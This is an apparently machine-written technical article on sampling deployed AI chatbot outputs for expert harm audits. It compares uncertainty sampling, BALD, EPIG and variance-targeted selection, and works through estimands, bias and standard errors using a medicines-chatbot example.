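# Choosing which deployed AI outputs to send for expert review: sampling for the quantity of interest or for classifier uncertainty

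## What does an auditor of deployed model outputs want to know?

An auditor of a deployed AI model examines outputs the model has already given to real users and reports something about them, most often what share is harmful. The auditor may work for the company that runs the model, a regulator or an outside body. Experts have time to read only a small fraction of the logged outputs, so someone has to choose which ones they review. One common rule is to choose the outputs whose labels an automatic classifier predicts with the least confidence. Another is to choose those whose review should teach the auditor most about the number in the final report. The two rules can select very different outputs from the same log.

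Such audits are needed even when a system has been tested before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point to outputs that nobody foresaw and to consequences that appear only when a system enters a new setting. They also report that organisations struggle to scale up human review as a system gains users.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from one week of traffic on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of the AI company Anthropic. A small model screened out most of them, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. To check the larger model, one person labelled 50 conversations, and the model gave exactly the same rating in 74%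 of them. Those 50 came from a separate set on which users had left feedback; for privacy, nobody read the raw transcripts of the main sample. The published rates, such as 0.076% of conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, therefore rest on automatic ratings. Expert review of the main sample would have been a stronger check, but at that rate a thousand conversations drawn at random would contain fewer than one severe case on average, which is why there is interest in choosing them some other way.

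### A million outputs and a thousand reviews

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its log for one month holds a million answers, and pharmacists have time to review a thousand.

The *pool* is the set of logged outputs the auditor can choose from, here the million answers. The term is standard in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm picks the examples that people should label. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses it in the same sense.

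A *review label* is the expert's verdict on one output under the current rubric. If the chatbot tells someone to take a double dose after missing one of a blood thinner, and the pharmacist marks the answer harmful, the label is 1. An answer marked harmless gets 0.

A *risk score* is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an output is harmful. The blood-thinner answer might score 0.7, and an answer about how to store eye drops 0.001. The classifier scores every output in the pool, but only the thousand that pharmacists read will have a label.

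Labels are better evidence than scores, but they are still judgements. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental-health situations, and agreement between experts on whether a response was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. Even a much lower error rate distorts the estimated rate of harm when harm is uncommon. If the pharmacists wrongly mark one harmless answer in a hundred as harmful, a true rate of 2% would be measured as nearly 3%, and choosing the sample better would not correct this.

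### The number in the report

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that the audit is meant to report; *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines it as the population quantity one wants to estimate. For the medicines chatbot the simplest estimand is the share of answers that are harmful:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs in the pool and $y_i$ is the label an expert would give to output $i$. If pharmacists would mark 20,000 of the million answers harmful, $R = 0.02$. The sum runs over the whole pool, including the 999,000 answers nobody will read, so $R$ has a definite value that the auditor never observes.

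An auditor can go wrong before sampling begins by not defining the quantity to be estimated. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the term. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million online comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. A platform that is free to choose between these figures has an obvious reason to publish the first. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that the question determines what to estimate, and that neither the records nor the algorithm can do so.

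$R$ treats a slightly misleading answer and a lethal one alike. Many auditors will not want that. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow an international safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, in defining risk by the severity of harm as well as its probability. An auditor who agrees can give each harmful output a severity weight $s_i$:

$$R_{\text{sev}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, y_i$$

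Suppose that 19,000 of the 20,000 harmful answers are minor, with weight 1, and the other 1,000 are dangerous, with weight 100. Then $R_{\text{sev}} = 0.119$, and the dangerous answers contribute 84% of it although they make up only 5% of the harmful answers. If reviewers missed all of the dangerous answers, $R$ would fall only from 2.0% to 1.9%, while $R_{\text{sev}}$ would fall from 0.119 to 0.019.

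The weights are a value judgement. The four-level scale of Sharma and colleagues ranks severe above moderate, but a ranking alone does not determine how many moderate cases equal one severe case. Someone has to decide that, and reviewing more outputs will not provide the answer. The choice of weights also affects how much a rating error matters. The larger model in their study came within one level of the human rating 96% of the time, but a one-level error is serious if neighbouring levels have weights of 1 and 100.

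A different correction counts the people whom each output reached. With $v_i$ for the number of people who saw output $i$:

$$R_{\text{exp}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i}$$

Most chatbot answers have one reader, but a company may store an answer and show it to everyone who asks the same question. Suppose the million answers have two million views in total, with 100,000 going to one harmful answer and one to each of the other 19,999 harmful answers. Harmful answers are still 2% of outputs, but they receive 6% of views. Meta's *Prevalence* counts views this way for content on Facebook and Instagram, and assumes that impact grows in proportion to views. This assumption is convenient but not well established, because a hundred people may read bad dosing advice and only one of them take the drug.

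The log usually records the weight $v_i$ before any expert review, so the auditor can use it when choosing which outputs to send. The auditor has to guess the other weight, severity, until an expert has read the output.

An auditor also needs to decide which unit to count, such as users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. These figures measure signs of distress in conversations, not rates of harmful answers. The unit alone may not explain the threefold gap, because the definitions also differ slightly, but someone who saw only one figure would get a different impression from someone who saw only the other.

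$R$ also describes only the month in the log, and a claim about next month's answers concerns a different quantity. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for benchmark tests. The same scores can be used to estimate a model's performance on one fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions, and the second estimate is more uncertain.

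### How far off an estimate may be

Since nobody can label the whole pool, the auditor labels a sample and computes an estimate, $\hat{R}$, from that sample. An output's *sampling probability* is the known chance that the auditor's procedure selects it for review. If the auditor draws 1,000 answers from the million uniformly at random, each has a sampling probability of 0.001.

*Bias* is the difference between $R$ and the average value of $\hat{R}$ over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Suppose the pharmacists read only the thousand answers with the highest risk scores and find 600 harmful ones. If $R is 2%, an auditor who reports a rate of 60% has a badly biased estimate, and reading the next thousand answers on the list would not remove the bias. Averaging the classifier's predictions instead of using experts also biases the estimate, because, as Wei and colleagues point out, classifiers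 make errors when compared with human labels.

*Variance* measures scatter: it is the average squared distance between $\hat{R}$ and its own mean over those imagined repetitions. For 1,000 random reviews and $R = 0.02$ the variance is $0.02 \times 0.98 / 1000$, or about 0.00002. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, which puts the scatter back into the units of $R$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.0044$$

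So the estimate will typically miss by about 0.44 percentage points. In most repetitions the pharmacists would find between 11 and 29 harmful answers, and the auditor would report a rate between 1.1% and 2.9%. Four times as many reviews would only halve the standard error. Random sampling is the baseline, and another rule improves on it if it gives a smaller standard error from the same thousand reviews without introducing bias.

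### Entropy and mutual information

Standard error measures how precise an estimate is. To choose the next output for review, the auditor also needs a way to predict how much they will learn from its label. Information theory provides one, which is easiest to explain with coins.

*Entropy*, written $H$, measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome with two possibilities, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, it is

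$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the unit is the bit. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two possibilities allow. A coin that lands heads 98% of the time has 0.14 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

*Mutual information* measures how much one thing tells about another. Put a fair coin and a two-headed coin in a bag and draw one without looking. The uncertainty about which coin it is amounts to 1 bit. Now toss it once. Tails, which has a probability of one quarter, proves that the coin is fair and leaves 0 bits. Heads, with a probability of three quarters, makes the two-headed coin twice as likely as the fair one and leaves 0.92 bits. On average 0.69 bits remain, so the toss removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the coin. That fall is the mutual information between the toss and the identity of the coin. In general, for a quantity of interest $\psi$ and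 an observation $y$,

$$I(\psi; y) = H[\psi] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[\psi \mid y]\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_y$ is the average over the values that $y$ might take. Bickford Smith and colleagues call the same quantity the expected information gain about $\psi$.

If a coin is already known to be fair, its next toss has a full bit of entropy, more than the 0.81 bits of the toss from the bag, but we learn nothing about the coin from the result. An outcome can be very hard to predict and still provide no evidence about what we want to know. The same is true in an audit, where the labels correspond to the tosses and $R$ corresponds to the coin.

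Entropy and variance both measure uncertainty, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) derives the choice between them from the decision being made. Variance is the right measure if the auditor will publish a single figure and the penalty for an error grows with its square. Entropy is the right measure if the auditor will publish a full probability distribution over $R$ and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value.

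### Estimating a rate, and other reasons to review

*Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a study of fairness audits for language models, treats auditing as estimating a target metric under uncertainty and distinguishes this from searching for failures. Many people do want to find failures, or have other goals. An operator may want to catch harmful outputs. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should then depend on whether anyone can intervene, the impact and the cost, as well as the chance that an output is wrong. A regulator may want to test whether $R$ is below some limit, such as 0.1%, and may care little about its exact value. An engineer may want the labels that will most improve the classifier, which is the usual purpose of active learning. A safety team may be looking for kinds of harm that are not yet in the rubric, which a precise estimate of $R$ will not reveal.

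An auditor who does want $R$, or one of its weighted versions, has to decide which outputs to send for a fixed number of reviews. The reviews could go to the outputs whose labels the classifier predicts least confidently, or to those whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about the estimand. The auditor needs to know which rule is better and when the difference is large enough to matter. No published study appears to have tested the second rule on expert review of deployed AI outputs, so the answer has to come from statistical theory and from experiments on closely related problems.

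Both rules assume that an expert could, in principle, label any output in the pool today. That is reasonable for some harms. A pharmacist, for example, can see that an answer gives the wrong dose, but the log usually has no record of whether anyone took it. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem and mostly measured the potential for harm, because a user who regrets acting on bad advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

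## What does sampling by classifier uncertainty choose, and what does it ignore?

*Uncertainty sampling* sends experts the outputs whose labels a classifier predicts with the least confidence. Lewis and Gale gave the method its name in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). They wanted to train a classifier cheaply, not to measure a rate. If one news item in a thousand belongs to some category and a person has time to label 500, a random sample will usually contain no members of the category at all, and a classifier cannot learn from that. Their procedure was a loop:

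1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Score every unlabelled example.
3. Pick the handful that the classifier predicts least confidently.
4. Ask a person to label them.
5. Retrain on all the labels so far and go back to step 2.

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists three common ways to carry out step 3. *Least confidence* takes the output whose most probable label has the lowest probability. *Margin sampling* takes the output with the smallest gap between its two most probable labels. Entropy-based sampling takes the output whose predicted label has the highest entropy. If $p_k(x)$ is the predicted probability that output $x$ has label $k$, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest of these probabilities, the rules are:

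$$\min_x\; p_{(1)}(x) \qquad\quad \min_x\;\big[p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)\big] \qquad\quad \max_x\;\Big[-\sum_k p_k(x)\log_2 p_k(x)\Big]$$

With only two labels, harmful and harmless, all three rules rank the outputs in the same order, starting with those whose risk scores are closest to 0.5. They can disagree when there are more labels. Suppose pharmacists grade answers as harmless, minor or dangerous, and the classifier assigns these grades probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one answer and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for another. Margin sampling picks the first answer because its top two grades are almost tied. The other two rules pick the second because its top probability is lower and its entropy is higher (1.57 bits against 1.07).

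These rules are old but still in use. *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses margin sampling to choose labelled examples for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about tables of data from examples in its input.

### Why it works for training

When a classifier sorts answers into harmful and harmless, labeling an answer that scores 0.5 may well move the boundary between the two and change the decisions on similar answers, whereas labeling one that scores 0.001 will seldom move it, because the classifier almost always gets such answers right already.

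Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 Associated Press headlines, with ten categories that each covered fewer than one headline in 200. They started each classifier with three members of its category, then added 996 labels, four at a time. For stories about box-office takings, about one headline in a thousand, uncertainty sampling produced a classifier that scored 0.70 on a measure combining the share of members it found with the share of its finds that were correct. Labelling the headlines the classifier rated most likely to be members gave 0.48, and training on every headline gave 0.65. In some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to do as well as uncertainty sampling.

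That factor probably overstates the method's advantage. In six of the ten categories, classifiers trained on uncertainty samples beat those trained on the full training set. This should not happen if the training procedure uses data well, and Lewis and Gale suspected that theirs handled large samples badly. No sampling method worked for one category. But the basic result is strong, and an engineer who wants a better harm classifier has good reason to send pharmacists the answers that score near 0.5.

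### Noise and ignorance

A classifier can score an answer 0.5 because experts disagree about it, or because the classifier wasn't trained on labels for similar answers. Suppose one answer says that a glass of wine with a certain antibiotic is probably fine, and pharmacists who know the evidence disagree about whether to mark it harmful. Another answer gives the wrong dose of a drug that reached the market last month. Any pharmacist would mark that answer harmful, but the classifier's training data has no labeled answers about the drug.

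The uncertainty about the wine answer is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from scatter in the labels, and more labels won't remove it however many we collect. The uncertainty about the new drug is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge, which a label can supply. A toss of a coin known to be fair has only aleatoric uncertainty, while a toss of the unidentified coin from the bag has both kinds.

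Uncertainty sampling does not separate uncertainty caused by noisy labels from uncertainty that more labels would reduce. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues found that selection by entropy alone performed poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the decision boundary. On many real datasets it did as well as their own method, which they took as a sign that those labels were mostly free of noise. Expert verdicts on harm are noisier, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians showed.

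### BALD

Houlsby and colleagues proposed an alternative, *BALD* (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). It is the expected information gain about $\theta$, the classifier's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A Bayesian classifier has a probability distribution over many plausible settings of $\theta$ instead of one fixed setting, and each label narrows that distribution.

Computing this directly is hard. There may be millions of parameters, and the auditor would have to update the classifier for every candidate output and every label it might receive. Bayes' rule gives an easier route:

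$$\begin{aligned}
\text{BALD}(x) &= \mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta \mid x, y)}{p(\theta)}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)}{p(y \mid x)}\right] \\
&= H\big[p(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line contains the ratio of each parameter setting's probability after seeing the label to its probability before. By Bayes' rule, this equals the ratio in the second line, which divides the probability that setting gives the label by the average probability over all settings. Splitting the logarithm gives the third line, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. Both terms are entropies of the label, which has only two possible values.

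We can check this with the coins. Averaged over the two types of coin in the bag, the predicted probability of heads is 0.75, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the two-headed coin has 0, so their average entropy is 0.5 bits. The difference is 0.31 bits, which matches the information gain computed by the longer method.

Engineers often train several copies of a classifier and treat each copy as one setting of $\theta$. Suppose all ten copies give the wine answer 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the predictions are then both 1 bit, so BALD is zero. If five copies give the new-drug answer 0.05 and five give it 0.95, the average prediction is again 0.5, but each copy's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so BALD is 0.71 bits. Uncertainty sampling would rank the two answers equally, but BALD ranks the new-drug answer much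 higher because the copies' predictions for it differ.

### Information about the wrong thing

BALD does not depend on which predictions anyone needs. Houlsby and colleagues considered this an advantage, since someone training a classifier may not know what inputs it will receive or which errors will matter most. An auditor knows both, because the log contains the pool and the estimand is fixed before the first review.

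In 2023 Bickford Smith and colleagues gave two demonstrations of how badly this can go wrong. In the first, a mathematical example, an unknown curve $\theta(x)$ has a Gaussian-process prior, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points have similar heights. The correlation between the heights at $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp(-(x-x')^2)$, which is close to zero once the points are more than about three units apart. The task is to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but the measurements are at $M, 2M, \ldots, M^2$.

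With $M = 10$ there are ten measurements, at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. They are so far apart that each one gives separate information about the curve, about half a bit, so BALD is about 5 bits for the set. But the nearest measurement is 9 units from the interval of interest, where the correlation is $e^{-81}$, so the measurements give essentially no information about the part of the curve that matters. As $M$ grows,

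$$\text{BALD} \to \infty \qquad \text{while} \qquad \text{EIG}_{\theta(x_*)} \to 0$$

for any $x_*$ between 0 and 1. An unlimited amount of information about the parameters can be worth nothing for the prediction.

The second demonstration was an experiment in sorting points on a plane into two classes, with most points near the centre and a few far out. Each run began with two labels from each class and stopped at 50 labels, and the researchers did 100 runs for each selection rule. With a pool of 100,000 points, BALD produced much less accurate classifiers than random choice. BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, even though every pool came from the same distribution. Larger pools contain more extreme points, and BALD selected those because model uncertainty was highest there.

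A log of a million chatbot answers is a large pool of this kind. It will contain garbled text, rare languages and nonsense typed by people testing the system. Copies of a classifier may disagree about all of these, and pharmacists could spend much of their time reviewing answers that teach them little about ordinary ones. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite similar results from Karamcheti and colleagues, who worked on questions about images in 2021. In that work, BALD did not beat random choice until the researchers removed a substantial part of the pool.

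Later work mostly supports the criticism. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes that BALD can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much further data would reduce predictive uncertainty. BALD is better understood as a rough measure of the short-run fall in parameter uncertainty, so it is useful for choosing data but not the best choice when the aim is prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found that mutual information, the quantity behind BALD, was the best measure for detecting inputs unlike the training data, but that a measure based on the count of wrong labels consistently did better for active learning. This fits the experiment with the growing pool, since a score that is good at finding unusual inputs will fill a sample with them.

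Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a more general result. In chatbot terms, suppose a classifier has labels only for English answers, and a hidden fact $J$ determines whether Portuguese answers are harmful but has no effect on English ones. The uncertainty about Portuguese is epistemic, yet a million more English labels would not reduce it, while one Portuguese label would remove it. So whether a label can remove uncertainty depends on where the label comes from. Young also derives the exact value of a new label $z$ for predicting a target label $y_*$:

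$$I(J; z) - I(J; z \mid y_*)$$

The first term is the information that $z$ gives about the hidden fact. The second is the information $z$ would still give about that fact if the target label were already known, which does not help predict the target. BALD counts only the first term, so it can give a high score to a label that does not help with the prediction.

The theorem also supports part of the case for seeking out unfamiliar outputs. If Portuguese answers were one in 100,000, a random sample of a thousand would probably contain none, so an auditor who cared about them would have to look for them. But disagreement between copies may be a poor guide to where to look. Young shows that it can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains, if training pushes every copy towards the same prediction. When neural networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement can reflect the size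 of their random starting weights, which an engineer chooses. These are extreme cases and most classifiers lie between them, so disagreement may still be informative, but I don't expect its size to mean much by itself.

Replacing BALD with a newer method may not help. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that several methods with different names and motivations approximate the same quantity. It puts methods that take account of the outputs to be predicted in a separate class. One of these is EPIG, the expected information gain about the label of a randomly drawn target output.

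### Why the average label gives the wrong rate

Suppose the auditor sends the pharmacists the thousand answers with scores nearest 0.5 and reports the share they mark harmful. On average that share is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} y_i\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} p_i$$

where $S$ is the set of $n$ reviewed answers and $p_i$ is the true probability that answer $i$ gets a harmful label. If the risk scores are accurate, every $p_i$ is about 0.5 and the auditor will report a rate of about 50%. They would report the same figure whether $R$ was 2% or 0.2%, provided that the pool held a thousand answers with scores near 0.5. If the pharmacists mark only 300 harmful, the auditor learns that scores near 0.5 are too high, which is worth knowing, but still learns very little about the rest of the pool.

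Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem for measuring a model's error in *Active Testing* (2021). The examples a model predicts least confidently tend to be harder than average, so their average error overstates the error on the whole test set, and overstates it more when the model is overconfident. When they sampled images of clothing in proportion to entropy and took an unweighted average, the estimate was clearly too high. Weighting can correct an uneven sample if every output had a known, nonzero chance of selection, but always taking the thousand outputs with scores nearest 0.5 gives the other 999,000 no chance.

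The selection formulas also don't account for how much each output counts in the estimand. For example, the label of the stored answer that received 100,000 of the chatbot's two million views moves the view-weighted rate $R_{\text{exp}}$ by five percentage points. Yet if that answer's risk score is 0.1, uncertainty sampling ranks it behind every answer that scores 0.4.

BALD is also a poor fit for auditing because it avoids answers with noisy labels. This helps in training, but those answers count towards the rate the auditor is estimating. Suppose 20,000 answers resemble the one about wine, and pharmacists would mark about half of them harmful. If the auditor knew that each answer had exactly a 50% chance of being marked harmful, they could estimate the total to within about 70 answers. But they have to estimate that chance from reviews, and a hundred random reviews would leave a standard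 error of about 1,000 answers, compared with 280 for a group of the same size in which 2% are harmful. The noisy group therefore needs more reviews, but BALD would give it none if every copy of the classifier predicted 0.5.

When Kossen and colleagues estimated the error of an image classifier, sampling by mutual information did worse than sampling by plain entropy, even though mutual information is popular for choosing training data. They add that sampling bias can be useful in training, where it often cancels part of the bias that comes from measuring error on the training data. Testing doesn't have that second bias, so the sampling bias is not offset.

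Someone labelling examples wants to know how good the classifier has become, to decide when to stop. Lewis and Gale wrote in 1994 that estimating this from a non-random sample would need new methods.

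## How can a review be valued by what it teaches about the quantity of interest?

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much its result should reduce uncertainty about whatever the experimenter wants to know. His proposal became the basis of Bayesian experimental design. It applies to an audit because each review is a small experiment whose result is the expert's label. For any quantity $\psi$, the value of reviewing output $i$ is the expected information gain $\text{EIG}_\psi(i) = I(\psi; y_i)$. As with the coins, this is the entropy of $\psi$ before the label minus its expected entropy afterwards.

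In Lindley's framework, $\psi$ can be any quantity we want to learn about, and the following rules differ only in that choice. If $\psi$ is the classifier's parameters $\theta$, the result is BALD. If $\psi$ is the label of a randomly drawn target output, the result is EPIG. If $\psi$ is $R$ or another estimand, the result is *estimand-targeted sampling*, which values each candidate review by the expected information gain about the estimand or the expected fall in its variance.

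Chakraborty, Huan and Catanach (2024), in *A Likelihood-Free Approach to Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, trace the information-based case for targets other than the parameters to José Bernardo. He proved in 1979 that a result never carries more information about a quantity predicted from the parameters than about the parameters themselves:

$$I(\psi; y) \le I(\theta; y)$$

A label's BALD score is therefore an upper bound on the information it carries about the underlying rate of harm. A label with a score of 0.03 bits carries at most 0.03 bits about that rate. (The label also counts directly toward $R$, but in a pool of a million that adds almost no information.) It may still be the best label available, because labels with much higher scores may carry even less information about the rate.

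### EPIG

Take one target output $x_*$, whose label $y_*$ the auditor would like to predict. Reviewing another output $x$ and getting the label $y$ reduces the entropy of $y_*$ by

$$H[p(y_* \mid x_*)] - H[p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]$$

Nobody knows $y$ before the review, and there are many possible targets, so Bickford Smith and colleagues average over both. The average is a mutual information between two labels:

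$$\begin{aligned}
\text{EPIG}(x) &= \mathbb{E}_{x_*,\,y}\Big[H[p(y_* \mid x_*)] - H[p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\left[\sum_{y}\sum_{y_*} p(y, y_* \mid x, x_*)\log\frac{p(y, y_* \mid x, x_*)}{p(y \mid x)\,p(y_* \mid x_*)}\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The fraction in the last line compares the probability of a pair of labels with what it would be if the labels were independent. If they are independent, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

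With $K$ copies of a classifier and $M$ randomly drawn targets, an engineer can estimate this directly. For each target, multiply a copy's prediction for the candidate by the same copy's prediction for the target, and average the products over the copies:

$$\hat{p}(y, y_* \mid x, x_*) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \theta_k)\,p(y_* \mid x_*, \theta_k)$$

Put this average into the sum above, then average the results over the $M$ targets.

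Five copies score the earlier answer about a new drug 0.05, and five score it 0.95. If the target is another answer about the same drug, and each copy gives both answers the same score, the two labels agree 90.5% of the time, averaged over the copies. Unrelated labels would agree 50% of the time. The mutual information between the two labels is 0.55 bits. If the target is instead an answer about storing eye drops, which every copy scores 0.001, the mutual information is zero. So if 1% of the pool concerns the new drug, and labels on those answers give no information about other answers, EPIG is 0.0055 bits, while BALD is 0.71 bits regardless of that share.

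Both predictions in each product have to come from the same copy. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) points out that independent draws would remove the dependence that EPIG measures.

EPIG takes about $MK$ operations per candidate, compared with $K$ for BALD in classification. With ten copies, a thousand targets and a million candidates, EPIG takes about ten billion operations and BALD about ten million. The engineer can store the classifier's predictions and reuse them, so I expect the extra computation to cost little compared with a thousand pharmacist reviews.

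Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, identify EPIG with the "mean marginal information gain" that the physicist David MacKay proposed in 1992. They also show that the label with the highest EPIG minimises the classifier's expected log loss on the targets, if the classifier's probabilities are right.

The targets don't have to be outputs that anyone can review. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention privacy as one reason they might not be. For example, a company might let pharmacists read only the conversations of users who consented, while the audit covers all users. The auditor can then draw targets from all conversations and candidates from those the pharmacists can read, as long as the classifier can process both.

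### What the 2023 experiments measured

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared EPIG with BALD in three sets of experiments. In the first, which used the earlier task of sorting points on a plane, EPIG largely avoided the extreme points that BALD picked and produced far more accurate classifiers.

The second set used public data: telescope readings in two classes, satellite images in six and recorded vowels in eleven. The researchers trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset, with a budget of 300 labels and 20 runs per rule. EPIG was clearly better than BALD in some of the six combinations and about equal in the others.

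The third set used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, in three versions:

- In *Curated MNIST* all ten digits were equally common, both in the pool and in the test.
- In *Unbalanced MNIST* each digit from 5 to 9 was ten times as common in the pool as each digit from 0 to 4, but the test was balanced.
- In *Redundant MNIST* the test contained only 1s and 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. If a rule selected any other digit, it got the label "neither".

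EPIG beat BALD and random choice on all three, and its lead over BALD was largest on Redundant MNIST. It also beat selection by predictive entropy, a form of uncertainty sampling. It did nearly as well with targets drawn from the pool instead of the test distribution. This is surprising for Redundant MNIST, because eight in ten of the pool targets were irrelevant digits.

A log of chatbot answers is probably more like Redundant MNIST than Curated MNIST, which is encouraging for EPIG. But all of these experiments measured how accurately a classifier labelled individual test examples, not the error of an estimated rate.

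### Making the rate the target

Now let $\psi = R$, and measure uncertainty by variance, which suits an auditor who will publish a single figure. The expected fall in variance from reviewing output $i$ is

$$\text{Var}(R) - \mathbb{E}_{y_i}\big[\text{Var}(R \mid y_i)\big] = \frac{\text{Cov}(y_i, R)^2}{\text{Var}(y_i)}$$

The left-hand side equals the variance of the auditor's revised estimate, $\mathbb{E}[R \mid y_i]$, because a label that is likely to move the estimate a long way removes a lot of uncertainty. If the revised estimate is linear in the label, its slope is $\text{Cov}(y_i, R)/\text{Var}(y_i)$. Squaring the slope and multiplying by $\text{Var}(y_i)$ gives the right-hand side.

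The formula is exact when the labels and $R$ are jointly Gaussian. It is also exact for a single label with two values, since a straight line can pass through any two points. It is an approximation when the label has several grades of harm.

The covariance is a sum over the whole pool:

$$\text{Cov}(y_i, R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{Cov}(y_i, y_j)$$

So a review is valuable if its label would change what the auditor expects of many other outputs. The term with $j = i$ is the label's direct contribution to $R$, and it is tiny when $N$ is a million.

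Suppose three answers all have an average risk score of 0.5, so uncertainty sampling cannot choose between them. For the new-drug answer and a piece of garbled text, some copies give a score of 0.05 and others 0.95. For the answer about wine and an antibiotic, some give 0.4 and others 0.6. For simplicity, assume that each copy gives similar answers the same score and that we learn nothing about one group of similar answers from labels in another.

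| Candidate | Similar answers in pool | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) | Expected fall in Var(R) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New drug | 10,000 | 0.71 | 5.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Garbled text | 10 | 0.71 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Wine and antibiotic | 20,000 | 0.03 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

BALD ranks the garbled text far above the wine answer. EPIG ranks the wine answer higher, but scores it only four times as high as the garbled text. Labelling the wine answer reduces the variance of $R$ about 9,000 times as much as labelling the garbled text. A label's EPIG score grows with the size of the group it informs, while the reduction in variance grows with the square of that size, because an error shared by the whole group pushes $R$ in one direction.

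### Individual labels and their average

An auditor can achieve either of two goals, predicting each label well or knowing the average label, without the other. For example, they may know roughly how many of the 20,000 wine answers are harmful without being able to predict whether any particular answer is.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the classifier gives each of 900,000 ordinary answers a 1% chance of being harmful, and the true rate is 2%. Treating all of them as harmless is right 98% of the time, and correcting the rate would not change any of those decisions. But the estimate of $R$ leaves out 9,000 harmful answers, which makes it 0.9 percentage points too low.

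EPIG also does not depend on the sign of a correlation. For two jointly Gaussian labels with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, which is the same for $\rho = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.5$. Suppose a label would show that the classifier has confused two kinds of answer, so that the expected rate of harm rises in one group and falls by the same amount in another group of equal size. Both changes add to EPIG because both improve predictions, but they correctly cancel in the sum for $\text{Cov}(y_i, R)$ because $R$ is unchanged.

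For a weighted estimand $\sum_j a_j y_j$, the covariance becomes $\sum_j a_j\,\text{Cov}(y_i, y_j)$. In the view-weighted rate $R_{\text{exp}}$, $a_j$ is answer $j$'s share of views, so the stored answer with 100,000 of the two million views has a weight of 0.05. With a risk score of 0.1, its label has a variance of 0.09. Even if it resembles no other answer, reviewing it removes $0.05^2 \times 0.09 = 0.000225$ from the variance of $R_{\text{exp}}$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

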